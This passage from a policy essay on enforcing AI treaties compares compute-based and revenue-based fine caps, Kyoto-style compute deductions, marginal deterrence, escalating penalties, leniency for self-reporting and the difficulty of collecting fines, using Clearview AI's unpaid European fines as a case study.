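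The print contains no explanation for the change. The reason may be that it also removed the yearly audit and the duty to report compute costs, which would have left the attorney general without a regular figure to apply the percentages to. Legislators later reduced the fixed sums as well.

Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended act dropped the $100 million compute cost test and instead covers "large frontier developers", which must have had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. The original bill would have covered a laboratory that spent $1 billion on a training run and sold nothing, but the amended act leaves it out unless its affiliates earn enough.

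### How the two caps compare

The table shows the cap for three developers that each carry out the same $1 billion training run. The invented developer's $1 billion includes the cost of hiding the run, but the table counts all of it as compute for simplicity. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Annual revenue | 3% of turnover | 10% of compute cost | 30% of compute cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 300 |
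| $20 billion | 600 | 100 | 300 |
| $400 billion | 12,000 | 100 | 300 |

The laboratory with no revenue benefits most from a revenue cap. Even with the AI Act's €15 million floor, its maximum fine would be less than a fifth of the $100 million that California's formula would have allowed. The revenue cap is the higher of the two for the invented developer, which would have to spend more than $6 billion on a single run before 10 percent of that cost exceeded 3 percent of its turnover.

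A cap based on compute has three advantages. Companies that commit the same breach face the same cap, whatever else they sell. It also works for a government laboratory, which has no turnover but uses chips with a market price. Unlike a revenue cap, it grows with the breach, so a developer that exceeds a limit tenfold risks a fine about ten times as large as one that barely exceeds it.

The percentages in the two bills are far too low to stop a profitable run, though. If the authority has an even chance of catching the hypothetical developer, a 10 percent fine adds an average of $50 million, or 5 percent, to the cost of a $1 billion run. A developer might accept the same increase from higher chip prices. Deterring that run would take a fine of more than $6 billion, over 600 percent of its cost. SB 1047 also allowed damages, punitive damages and court orders, so the fine did not have to deter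 violations by itself.

The percentages would work even worse at the lower limits in the draft treaties. While SB 1047 was pending, the law firm Foley & Lardner estimated that training a model with 10²⁶ operations would cost about $100 million. At that price, a run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues, would cost about $3 million. Their treaty treats such a run as a threat to humanity, but the most a regulator could fine a first violator would be 10% of that cost, or $300,000.

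A treaty could instead set the cap at the highest of three amounts: a share of turnover, several times the cost of the run, and a large fixed sum. The fixed sum would matter most for small runs close to the limit, where the other two amounts might both be low.

### What counts as the cost of training?

DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that training its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at an assumed rental rate of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek acknowledged that this figure left out earlier research and experiments. A cap of 10 percent of that figure would be $560,000. Yet DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and R1 is one of the models that would have broken the ban that Scher and colleagues propose.

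Before its main training run, a developer usually tests ideas in many smaller runs, some of which fail. Afterwards, it trains the model further, for example by rewarding it for correct answers. This later training used to take relatively little computing power, but in 2025 xAI said that for its Grok 4 model it was on the same scale as the initial training.

American legislators have differed on which computing power to count. New York's first bill counted compute "used in training a model", while a later version counted only "the final training run". The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that regulators count the original run and later modifications when deciding which models California's SB 53 covers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* indicates that New York's amended act also counts the original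 run, but neither law now uses the count to set a fine.

Suppose the hypothetical developer spent $2 billion on experiments, $1 billion on the main run and $0.5 billion on further training. The 10 percent cap would be $100 million if only the main run counted, $150 million if further training were added and $350 million if everything counted. If experiments did not count, the developer could lower its cap by calling an early stage of the main run an experiment. Counting them would raise the cap for developers that tested their ideas carefully, but that is the smaller problem, as it is with safety research. Counting all the compute a developer used for research and training over the previous two years would leave the least room for dispute about what counts.

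A developer that owns its chips pays less per hour than one that rents them, because the rental price includes the cloud company's profit. Using the market price for everyone, as both states' bills did, avoids having to examine each developer's accounts. A market price is harder to find for chips that nobody rents out, such as those a company designs for its own use. Prices also differ between countries, and large customers negotiate secret discounts. New York's first bill specified average US prices, which China would be unlikely to accept in a treaty. The treaty's agency could publish its own price for each type of chip and update it every quarter.

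Chip-hours are also easier to establish than the number of operations. A secret 90-day run on 100,000 H100 chips would take 216 million chip-hours, worth $432 million at $2 an hour. The number of operations is harder to pin down. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, but developers achieve only part of that in practice. The run would use 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations if they achieved 30 percent and 3.9 × 10²⁶ if they achieved 50 percent, and inspectors who arrived later might find it hard to tell which was right.

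Falling compute prices would lower the cap every year. If prices fell by 30 percent a year, a training run that costs $1 billion now would cost $343 million in three years, and the 10 percent cap on it would fall from $100 million to $34 million. If better algorithms also halved the compute needed for a given capability each year, a developer could build an equally capable model for about $43 million after three years. The cap would then be only $4.3 million, though the model would be at least as dangerous as the original. A treaty would therefore have to raise the percentage regularly or rely on the fixed sum.

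Public estimates of training costs are too uncertain to base a fine on. Foley & Lardner cite an estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ operations for Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest known training run at the time. At their price for compute, it would have cost about $50 million, but Stanford University's 2024 AI Index estimated about $191 million. A 10 percent cap would have been about $5 million using the first figure and $19 million using the second. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do not normally publish training costs and have not done so for their newest models, so an agency would need the power to obtain the records.

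### Penalties paid in compute

A treaty could also penalize an offender by taking away compute instead of money. The agency could reduce how much training a state or developer may do in future, stop it from receiving new chips, or make it give up chips it already has. This would work well against cash-rich developers, since a company with $100 billion in the bank can pay a large fine and train as much as before.

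The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty agreed in 1997, includes a penalty of this kind. The protocol limited the greenhouse gases that industrialised countries could emit between 2008 and 2012. The compliance rules, published by the UNFCCC, the protocol's parent UN climate convention, required a country to give up 1.3 tonnes of its next allowance for every tonne it emitted over the limit. The country also had three months to submit a plan for meeting its next target, and it could not sell allowances to other countries until the compliance committee's enforcement branch restored that right.

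The extra 0.3 tonnes worked like interest on a loan. Over five years, it came to about 5.4 percent a year, which is not a harsh rate for a government that wants to put off an expensive or unpopular policy.

The economist Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, gives several reasons why the deduction could not force a country to comply. It was not legally binding, because the protocol required an amendment to make any penalty binding and the members had not adopted one. Each country also had to consent to its next allowance, so a country that owed 130 tonnes could insist on an allowance 130 tonnes larger, which would cancel the penalty. Or it could accept the deduction and exceed the limit again, which would carry the debt into the following period. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN's panel of climate scientists, cites an earlier argument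 by Barrett that a country could postpone action indefinitely in this way.

Barrett's underlying objection is that the offender had to punish itself. He contrasts this with a dispute over steel tariffs that the United States imposed in 2002. When the World Trade Organization found them unlawful, the European Union prepared tariffs on American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, an important state in the coming presidential election. The United States dropped the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect.

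Other countries could have enforced Kyoto's ban on selling allowances, but Barrett doubted that they would. Shutting out a large seller would raise the price for every country that needed to buy.

Later events support him. Canada's emissions in 2005 were about 30 percent above its target, and it left the protocol in December 2012, just before the first period ended. Japan and Russia stayed but took no target for the second period, so they would have had no allowance to reduce. The compliance committee appears never to have applied the deduction.

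A country over its limit could also easily avoid a breach by buying surplus allowances from other countries, even during the 100 days after experts had finished reviewing its emissions for the final year. Many former communist countries had received allowances well above what they were already emitting. Carbon Market Watch (2013), a campaign group, reports an estimated surplus of more than 13 billion tonnes from the first period, of which Russia held 5.8 billion and Ukraine 2.6 billion.

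### A compute deduction in practice

Suppose an AI agreement gives a state a yearly allowance of 10 units for all frontier training on its territory, where one unit is 10²⁶ operations. In the first year the state uses 13 units, which is 3 over its allowance. With Kyoto's multiplier of 1.3, it loses 3.9 units from its second-year allowance, which leaves 6.1.

If the state ignores the cut and uses 10 units again, it exceeds its reduced allowance by 3.9 units and loses 5.07 units in the third year. If it keeps using 10 units a year, the deduction grows to 11.1 units in the sixth year, more than the whole allowance. On paper, the state has then lost the right to train any frontier model, but it has not yet given up any computing. It could also have avoided the problem in the second year by demanding an allowance of 13.9 units as a condition of staying in the agreement.

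An AI agreement could deal with some of these weaknesses in advance. It could fix allowances for ten years, so that an offender could not bargain over its next allowance, and write the deduction into the treaty itself. It could forbid states from buying allowances to cover past excess use. It should also stop them from saving unused allowances, which Kyoto allowed. One tonne of carbon dioxide does about as much harm as another, but a state that saved compute for five years could use it all on one very dangerous model.

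Deducting compute from a state's total for the next year only works under an agreement that limits total training. If the treaty bans individual runs above a certain size, there may be no allowance to reduce. A deduction would also imply that a state could train a forbidden model now if it trained less later. For breaches of the central limit, taking away chips makes more sense.

In the secret run on 100,000 chips, Kyoto's multiplier of 1.3 would keep the same number of chips idle for 117 days, at a cost of $562 million in lost rental value. That is close to the invented developer's revenue cap of $600 million. But with this multiplier, the developer's expected loss of compute exceeds its gain only if the chance of detection is above 1 / 1.3, or 77 percent, assuming compute is worth the same to the developer later as it is now. With an even chance of detection, the multiplier would have to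 exceed 2, and the chips would be idle for more than 180 days. If the run also brought a net gain of three times its cost, as in the invented case, the multiplier would have to exceed 6, and the chips would be idle for about a year and a half.

Idle time may hurt a developer more than the rental value of its chips suggests, because competitors keep training while those chips are off. This gives idle time an advantage over a fine if the developer broke the rules to get ahead. However, the same chips usually serve customers, who may include hospitals and government offices. The agency could let the developer keep serving existing models and stop only new training, but then it would have to check what the chips were doing.

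Stopping chip deliveries doesn't rely on a state to punish itself, since a supplier in another country can refuse to ship. It works best against states that import their chips. It would do little to the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips, and its effect on China would shrink as Chinese production grows. The supplier's country also loses sales, so its government may be reluctant to act, much as Barrett expected of countries that traded in allowances. Confiscating chips removes capacity permanently, and the agency could sell them or lend them to safety researchers. But officials would need the host state's cooperation to remove them from a data centre.

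### Checking compliance and getting honest reports

Inspectors could check fairly easily that chips are idle by looking at the site's power meter and cooling equipment. They would also have to make sure the developer was not renting replacements, so the ban would have to cover cloud services and every company in the developer's group.

A reduced training allowance is harder to monitor. The agency would need a register of large chip clusters, records of how developers used them, and a way to tell training from serving customers, because a developer could disguise one as the other. SB 1047 would have created part of this system. Operators of very large clusters would have had to identify customers who rented enough compute to train a covered model, assess whether they intended to do so, keep records for seven years, and be able to shut down a customer's work promptly. The rules covered clusters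 that could perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100s at the precision commonly used for training. A treaty would need a much lower threshold, because a developer could have escaped these checks by spreading a run over smaller sites.

The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *The Treaty Compliance Challenge* notes that most states insist on reporting on themselves in environmental treaties, which makes the credibility of their figures a central concern. Under an AI agreement, states would have reason to exaggerate their compute use before the agreement set allowances, in order to receive larger ones, and to underreport it afterwards.

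A cap based on compute cost, like one based on revenue, would give developers a reason to understate the figure to reduce a possible fine. Understating revenue makes a company look less successful to investors and may break securities law. But developers already keep their compute secret from competitors, so understating it would attract less attention and do them little harm.

A higher deduction for hidden compute would help encourage honest declarations. If a state loses 1.3 units for each excess unit it declares and k units for each hidden unit that inspectors find, it does better by declaring only if k times the probability of detection is greater than 1.3. With an even chance of detection, k must be above 2.6. If inspectors would find only one hidden unit in five, k must be above 6.5, and a state that failed to declare a few excess units because of an accounting error could lose several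 years of training. The agency could keep the multiplier lower by collecting its own figures from chip makers and electricity companies, which would not face the penalty.

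## How should penalties rise for repeated or continuing breaches?

Penalties can rise in four ways. A second breach can carry a larger fine than the first, as in New York, where the maximum rises from $1 million to $3 million. A daily fine can grow the longer a breach lasts. A law can set a higher maximum for more serious conduct, as the EU's AI Act does for prohibited uses of AI. Or an authority can move from fines to restrictions, for example by suspending a developer's licence to train large models.

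Higher fines for repeat offences affect developers with a record of breaches, and a rising daily rate affects those whose breach the authority has found. Neither does much to deter a developer that plans to break the rules once, in secret, for a very large gain. To deal with that developer, the authority needs either a severe enough penalty for a first offence or the ability to stop the breach.

### Why small breaches need smaller fines

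Suppose a treaty set a flat fine of $7 billion for any training run above its compute limit. The hypothetical developer's forbidden run would bring a net gain of $3 billion and have a 50% chance of being detected, so the expected fine of $3.5 billion would deter it. Now suppose the developer discovers, partway through a lawful run, that a counting error has taken it 10% over the limit. Its net gain is $0.2 billion if it stops there and $3 billion if it continues to the full forbidden size. The expected fine is the same either way, so continuing leaves it $2.8 billion better off than stopping.

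A fine of $0.6 billion for the small excess now makes stopping the better choice, even though the fine for the full run stays at $7 billion. The developer expects to lose $0.1 billion if it stops and $0.5 billion if it carries on.

Economists call this effect marginal deterrence. George Stigler introduced the phrase in 1970, according to Freakonomics' *Sir Thomas More*, although the Italian criminologist Cesare Beccaria had the idea two centuries earlier. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974, a reprint of the 1970 article), Stigler gives the example of a thief who would lose a hand for taking five dollars and so might as well take $5,000.

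Let N₁, F₁ and p₁ be the net gain, fine and detection probability for the smaller breach, and N₂, F₂ and p₂ the same for the larger one. A developer that is going to break the rule anyway will choose the smaller breach if

p₂ × F₂ − p₁ × F₁ > N₂ − N₁.

The extra expected fine has to exceed the extra gain. In the example, the extra expected fine is $3.2 billion and the extra gain is $2.8 billion. No schedule of fines could achieve this under the AI Act's cap of $0.6 billion, because with a 50% chance of detection the expected fines for the two breaches could differ by at most $0.3 billion.

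The top fine can be lower if larger breaches are more likely to be detected. Stigler expects a state to pursue a larger crime more tenaciously, and a larger training run is also easier to find. If inspectors had a 60 percent chance of catching the full run and a 50 percent chance of catching the small excess, a top fine of about $5.2 billion would be enough.

Stigler also explains why a first offender can usually receive a lighter penalty. The offence may have been close to an accident, with little chance of repetition, so a heavy penalty would be unnecessary. With each further offence, the authority can better judge how inclined the offender is to break the rules.

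Repeat offenders are also more likely to be caught. If each secret run has a 50 percent chance of detection, inspectors have an 87.5 percent chance of finding at least one of three. Stigler concludes that criminals have a strong incentive to make very few attempts for very large sums. Penalties that start low and rise only with repetition would strengthen that incentive, because a developer could get everything it wanted from one breach and pay the first-offence rate.

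### Escalation in existing laws

The table compares the maximum fines that the invented developer, with revenue of $20 billion, would face if each of three sets of rules applied to it.

| Rules | First breach | Repeat | Developer's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Up to $1 million | Up to $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU Digital Markets Act | Up to 10% of turnover | Up to 20% of turnover | $2 billion, then $4 billion |
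| EU cartel rules | Calculated fine, up to 10% of turnover | Up to 100% more for each earlier infringement, with the same 10% cap | $2 billion both times |

The RAISE Act's figures come from the final text published by the New York State Senate. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly wanted a $1 million maximum with no increase for repeat offenders, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Either maximum would be trivial for the invented developer.

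The act does not require the second violation to resemble the first. A developer that published a document late and then ignored its own safety framework would face the higher maximum of $3 million for ignoring the framework, which seems right. If the order were reversed, the higher maximum would apply to the late document, although the penalty must also reflect the severity of the violation.

The EU's Digital Markets Act governs the largest online platforms, or "gatekeepers". According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the European Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, and up to 20 percent if it commits the same or a similar infringement on the same service within eight years. If the Commission issues three decisions against a company in eight years, it can investigate the company for "systematic non-compliance". If the company has also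 kept or strengthened its market position, the Commission can order changes to its conduct or structure and temporarily ban it from buying other digital businesses.

Raising the ceiling does not guarantee a larger fine. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million and Apple €500 million, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The DMA's Teeth*. Both fines were well under 1 percent of the company's annual revenue, so the Commission could fine either company several times as much for a repeat breach and still stay far below even the lower ceiling.

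The European Commission's cartel guidelines raise the fine itself for repeat offenders. The 1998 version produced fines that were too low for them, according to the Commission's *Fines for breaking EU Competition Law* (2021). Under the 2006 version, each earlier finding of infringement can raise the fine by up to 100 percent, as Chambers explains.

The cap can cancel that increase. In the earlier example of an unlawful model sold in Europe for three years, the calculation gave a fine of $2.4 billion. One previous infringement could double it to $4.8 billion, but the 10 percent cap would limit the hypothetical developer's fine to $2 billion, the same as for a first offence. A technology group with revenue of $400 billion would pay the full $4.8 billion. Any treaty that caps fines at a percentage of revenue needs a higher cap for repeat offenders, as the DMA has, or the increase will have no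 effect on companies that sell little besides AI.

The Commission has also applied increases inconsistently. Mondaq compares two companies in a synthetic rubber cartel. The Commission raised both companies' fines by 50 percent for earlier cartels, although the Italian energy company Eni had two and the German chemicals company Bayer had one.

Another part of the guidelines would suit an AI agreement better. Cartel fines grow with each year of the infringement, so a very short cartel could otherwise draw only a small fine. To deter companies from even trying, the Commission adds 15 to 25 percent of one year's sales, however long the cartel lasted. A treaty that multiplied fines by duration would need a similar fixed amount, since a forbidden training run might last only three months.

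### When is a breach a repeat?

The DMA treats a breach as a repeat only if it involves the same service, which works for a search engine that lasts for decades. But frontier developers often replace a model within a year or two, so if a treaty counted only breaches involving the same model, a developer would get a clean record with each release. The treaty should instead count breaches of the same duty, so that skipping a required test for two different models counts as a repeat.

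A company's record of earlier breaches should also include those by other companies in its corporate group. The European Commission treated Eni as a repeat offender because of decisions in 1986 and 1994 against two of its subsidiaries. Mondaq's *Conditions for qualifying as a serial cartel offender clarified* says the EU's General Court objected because Eni had never had a chance to dispute that it controlled those subsidiaries at the time. In March 2015 the Court of Justice held that a parent can be a repeat offender even if the earlier decisions were not addressed to it. White & Case's *Recidivism revisited* (2015) says the judgment raises important questions about the rights of defence.

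Without the Court of Justice's rule, a developer could train each forbidden model in a new subsidiary and be treated as a first offender every time. But the General Court's concern was reasonable, since a company may struggle to find evidence about who controlled a subsidiary twenty years ago. An AI agency could avoid this problem by naming the parent in the first decision and letting it dispute then that it controlled the subsidiary. A laboratory's record should also stay with it when it changes owners, because otherwise a developer could clear the record by selling the company.

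EU courts count a new infringement as a repeat only if most of it took place after the earlier decision, Mondaq reports. This is fair to a company that did not yet know it was breaking the law, but companies benefit when that decision is delayed. If the first decision took two years, a developer could skip the tests for four models in the meantime and all four would be first offences. An AI treaty could instead count breaches as repeats if they begin more than 30 days after the developer receives formal notice of the first breach, provided the agency later proves that breach.

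A past breach should eventually stop raising the penalty for new ones. In a 2007 case involving the food company Danone, the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission could find a repeat infringement even though its rules set no time limit on counting earlier ones (summary on Lexploria). The Commission used the 1986 decision against Eni in 2006, twenty years later. The DMA's eight years would be a sensible limit for breaches of an AI agreement's central rules, and three years would be enough for late paperwork.

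If the compute limit changes, a developer that broke the old limit and then breaks the new one has failed in the same duty twice, so the second breach should count as a repeat. A run that was lawful when it took place should never count as an earlier breach.

### Persuasion first?

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argue that a regulator should normally begin with persuasion. Only if the company does not respond should the regulator move to warnings, then fines, criminal penalties and finally the loss of a licence. They draw these measures as a pyramid with the mildest at the wide base, because the regulator should use those most often. Punishment is expensive, and companies punished for a first mistake may stop sharing information and start looking for loopholes.

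In their account, persuasion works partly because the company knows it could be penalised if it doesn't comply. A regulator whose only penalty is drastic is in a weak position, because companies expect it to hesitate to use that penalty. The drafted AI treaties, which contain no fines, have this problem with minor breaches.

The approach suits late reports, poor records and honest mistakes, but it is much too slow for a forbidden training run. A developer could finish a 90-day run before receiving a second warning. The Commission's cases against Apple and Meta under the DMA took 13 months to reach a first fine. The DMA allows structural remedies only after three such decisions and then an investigation that can last another 12 to 18 months.

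The pyramid also assumes that the regulator will deal with the same company many times and can learn from how it responds, but a developer may want only one successful run. In his later work, Braithwaite treats starting at the bottom as a presumption that a regulator can override. An AI agreement should override it for concealment and for breaches of the central limit.

An agency acting within days will sometimes be wrong. It could still order a pause on preliminary evidence, as the European Commission can under the Digital Markets Act when users face serious and irreparable damage, but the order could lapse after 30 days unless a panel of independent judges confirmed it.

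### An escalation scheme for an AI agreement

The scheme below applies these principles to the invented developer. Its amounts are illustrations.

| Breach | First time | Repeat | If it continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing incident report | Seven days to file, then $100,000 a day | $1 million a day, with no grace period | After 30 days of fines, a ban on releasing new models |
| Skipped safety test | $400 million | $800 million | Withdrawal of the model until the developer completes the test |
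| Inspectors refused entry | $100 million a day after the first 24 hours | $200 million a day | After seven days of fines, the agency presumes a concealed run |
| Concealed run above the limit | $9 billion and a suspended training licence | $9 billion and permanent loss of the licence | Shutdown of the data centre |

The fine for a skipped test is based on the developer's gain from launching a month early, about $0.16 billion. If the chance of detection is 50%, a fine above $0.32 billion deters it. The $9 billion fine for a concealed run is three times the developer's gain from that run. Moving from a skipped test to a concealed run adds $4.3 billion to the expected fine and about $2.8 billion to the gain, so the gap between the two fines satisfies the condition for marginal deterrence.

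An aggregate cap of 5 percent of revenue, or $1 billion over any twelve months, covers the first three breaches. The concealed run falls outside it. Suppose that within one year the developer does the following:

- It files an incident report 37 days late. After seven days of grace, it owes $3 million.
- It files a second report 20 days late and owes another $20 million.
- It releases a model without the required test, which adds $400 million for a total of $423 million.
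- It turns inspectors away. The total reaches $923 million after five days of fines and hits the $1 billion cap on the sixth.

From then on, the developer's only financial reason to admit the inspectors is the seven-day deadline. The day after it passes, the agency can presume a concealed run and charge $9 billion. A developer that had not concealed a run could still rebut the presumption by admitting the inspectors and handing over its records.

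A guilty developer might use the week to erase the evidence and then let the inspectors in. The agency would therefore need power and network records from outside suppliers, which the developer cannot delete. A deliberately false report, like a refusal to admit inspectors, should carry the penalty for whatever it conceals.

### Reductions for self-reporting

Heavy penalties can discourage a developer from admitting a breach, so competition authorities reward companies that come forward. The European Commission gives full immunity to the first cartel member whose evidence allows a targeted inspection. Members that come forward later can have their fines reduced by up to 50 percent, and a company that settles gets a further 10 percent reduction. In December 2025 the Commission fined several battery makers and their trade association about €72 million, according to Batteries International's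 *EU fines lead battery firms, EUROBAT, over price-fixing* (2025). Clarios, another member, was not fined because it had revealed the cartel.

Cartel members have reason to confess quickly because another member may confess first. A developer with a secret training run may have no accomplice to fear. An agency could create some of the same pressure by offering immunity to a cloud company, chip supplier or contractor that helped with the run and then reports it, and by protecting employees who report it.

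Full immunity for the developer itself would be a mistake if it kept the model, because it could carry out the run, confess and keep the $3 billion gain. A partial reduction can work. A developer that stays silent expects to pay $4.5 billion, half of the full $9 billion fine, so it has a reason to confess if the reduced fine is lower. The reduced fine must also stay above $3 billion, or the breach becomes profitable again. A 60 percent reduction, to $3.6 billion, meets both conditions.

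Granting full immunity would be safer if the developer confessed before the model had earned anything and then deleted it. The developer would lose the $1 billion it had spent and gain nothing. The agency would still have to prove that no copy remained.

The order of the calculation also affects the fine. The Commission applies its cap before its reductions for confession. In the repeat-offender example, it would cut the $4.8 billion fine to the $2 billion cap and then halve it to $1 billion. If it halved the fine first, to $2.4 billion, the cap would still reduce it to $2 billion, and the developer would gain nothing by confessing.

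### Restrictions after fines

Once a fine reaches its cap, or a developer has shown that it will pay and keep breaking the rule, a treaty needs penalties that take away the developer's ability to break it. The most direct is suspending the developer's licence to train AI models.

*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, goes furthest in this direction. It proposes licences for models above a certain size and gives national regulators the power to shut down training runs, revoke licences permanently and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases, a regulator could dissolve the company and auction its assets. These powers would work only if the regulator could act against its own government's wishes. That would be hard to guarantee anywhere, and especially in China, where regulators answer to the Communist Party. Local officials there may also protect companies that bring growth.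 In the 2010s, some provincial governments under-reported industrial pollution until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. An AI treaty would need international inspectors to make similar checks.

In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. The secretary could use this emergency power even if the company had never been fined. A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would make such an order easier to carry out by requiring developers to maintain a way to suspend or shut down their advanced systems.

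An emergency power of this kind is the best answer to the objection that gradual escalation is too slow. But if the agency can use it only when a risk is "imminent", it could act too late. A secret training run may be months away from producing anything dangerous, and by the time the risk is imminent the developer may have copied the model. A treaty could instead let the agency order a pause whenever it has good evidence of a run above the limit, without having to show how soon harm would follow.

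A licence suspension depends on the home state, so other countries need their own measures. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialised chips to them. A state might have to write these bans into its law to keep its own certificate. The bans would then apply automatically, and governments would have to organise to avoid them.

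Trager and colleagues take the idea from aviation and shipping. A United Nations agency audits how well each country supervises its airlines, and the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar airlines from a country that falls short. In practice, it usually lets them keep existing flights but not add new ones. An AI agreement could copy that intermediate stage. Developers in a country on probation could keep serving foreign customers with existing models but could not sell new ones abroad.

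Losing certification would hurt every developer in the country, including those that obeyed the rules. That is reasonable if the government hid a run or refused to penalise one, but not if a single company deceived the government. The measure would also be hard to use against the United States, because businesses everywhere use American AI and the importing countries would bear much of the cost. Trager and colleagues limit their proposal to civilian AI, so a military laboratory could break the treaty without putting its country's certificate at risk.

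A ban on chip exports takes longer to have an effect. A developer that already owns 100,000 chips can finish its training run without another delivery, so the ban mainly limits its next model. It makes more sense as a penalty for repeated breaches than as a way to stop a breach in progress.

Criminal liability reaches the executives who made the decision, even when the company can easily afford the fine. Prosecutors have to meet a higher standard of proof, and a trial may come years after the training run. Prosecution should therefore begin alongside a suspension, not after fines have failed. A treaty could reserve criminal liability for people who knowingly hid a run or lied to inspectors, so that engineers who miscounted FLOP would have no reason to fear prison and would report their mistakes.

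In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, announced a bill that would begin with the heaviest penalties. It would permanently ban companies from developing superintelligence and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and forced dissolution for companies. WLRN quotes a definition of superintelligence that includes systems able to "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Some laboratories already claim to be close to that level.

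If superintelligence would be as dangerous as the bill's sponsors believe, penalties of that size are proportionate. But they would not deter a company that had just crossed the line from going further. It would already face dissolution, so it would risk no heavier corporate penalty by building a far more capable system. The bill could give such a company a reason to stop by offering a lesser penalty if it reported the system at once, shut it down and let inspectors confirm the shutdown.

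## What happens if a state or developer refuses to pay?

Regulators don't always collect the fines they impose. Ireland's Data Protection Commission polices most of the big American technology companies in Europe, because their European headquarters are in Dublin. Between 2020 and early 2026, it imposed a little over €4 billion in fines under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and collected about €20 million, or 0.5%. In September 2026 it fined Google another €403 million, according to Euronews' *Another Big Tech fine* (2026).

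Most of the unpaid Irish money is only delayed, because a court has to confirm each fine before the regulator can collect it, and appeals take years. The companies have offices and bank accounts in Ireland, so they will have to pay if they lose. But delay makes a fine cheaper. If the hypothetical developer can earn 8 percent a year on its money, a $6 billion fine paid after five years costs it the equivalent of $4.1 billion today. A treaty could include interest on late fines or, as the European Commission does with competition fines, require companies that appeal to pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee.

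A company with no assets in the country that fines it can ignore the fine altogether.

### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, a New York company, copies photographs of faces from the internet and lets police forces search them. It claims to hold more than 60 billion photographs, according to noyb, an Austrian privacy group. Five European authorities have fined it.

| Country | Date | Fine | Extra penalty for not complying | Known payments |
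|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million | None | None |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million | None | None, case on appeal |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | None | None |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million | €5.2 million | None |
| Netherlands | May 2024 | €30.5 million | Up to €5.1 million | None |

A daily fine puts no pressure on a company that doesn't expect to pay it. The French regulator gave Clearview two months to stop collecting data on people in France and prove it had done so, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day it was late, SecurityWeek reported. Clearview sent no proof, and in April 2023 the regulator charged it €5.2 million, according to *Facial recognition* (2023), a notice on the website of the EU's data protection board (EDPB). That equals 52 days at the daily rate.

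The Dutch regulator concluded that Clearview had knowingly carried on despite the earlier penalties, according to the Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU’s General Data Protection Regulation* (2024). The regulator also issued four orders backed by separate penalties. Clearview replied that the GDPR did not apply to it because it had no place of business or customers in the EU, according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024). That argument is legally weak, because the GDPR covers foreign companies that monitor people in the EU, but in practice the regulators had nothing of Clearview's to seize.

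Computable's *AP toont tanden in acties tegen Uber en Clearview* (2024) reports that the Dutch regulator could not send a bailiff to the United States or use the Dutch state's collection agency there, and could not shut down Clearview's servers, which were all outside the EU. It began looking into whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable, or have them arrested if they entered the EU. Three years after imposing its own fine, the Italian regulator was working with the US Federal Trade Commission just to notify Clearview officially, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*.

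In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. According to The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025), the group says the company has paid none of the EU fines. Austrian law allows criminal penalties for some data protection breaches, so executives could risk prison if they travelled to Europe. If they want to travel there, that risk might worry them more than a fine they can ignore.

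Britain is the one European country where Clearview has fought its fine in court. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the regulator, the ICO, had no power over the company. In October 2025 a higher tribunal reversed most of that ruling and sent the case back for a decision on the fine itself, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Clearview appealed, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. Citing a summary by an opponent in the case, Rijo (2026) reports in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* that one of Clearview's arguments is that British law doesn't cover its work for foreign governments. No ruling had been reported by early December. If Clearview loses, the tribunal still has to decide whether the fine was justified, and if it was, the regulator has to find a way to collect it.

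Clearview also told the court that an order to delete its data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The company therefore seems to fear losing its database more than losing £7.5 million. An AI developer might likewise fear an order to delete a model more than a fine.

American courts have had more success. In 2024 Clearview agreed to settle a combined set of privacy lawsuits in an Illinois court. It had little cash, so it offered the people in its database a 23 percent stake. Lawyers estimated that the stake could be worth more than $50 million.

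A frontier developer with millions of European customers would have a great deal to lose by refusing to pay, so Clearview's example applies poorly to it and much better to a laboratory that sells only at home or trains models for its own use.

### Why foreign courts won't collect a fine

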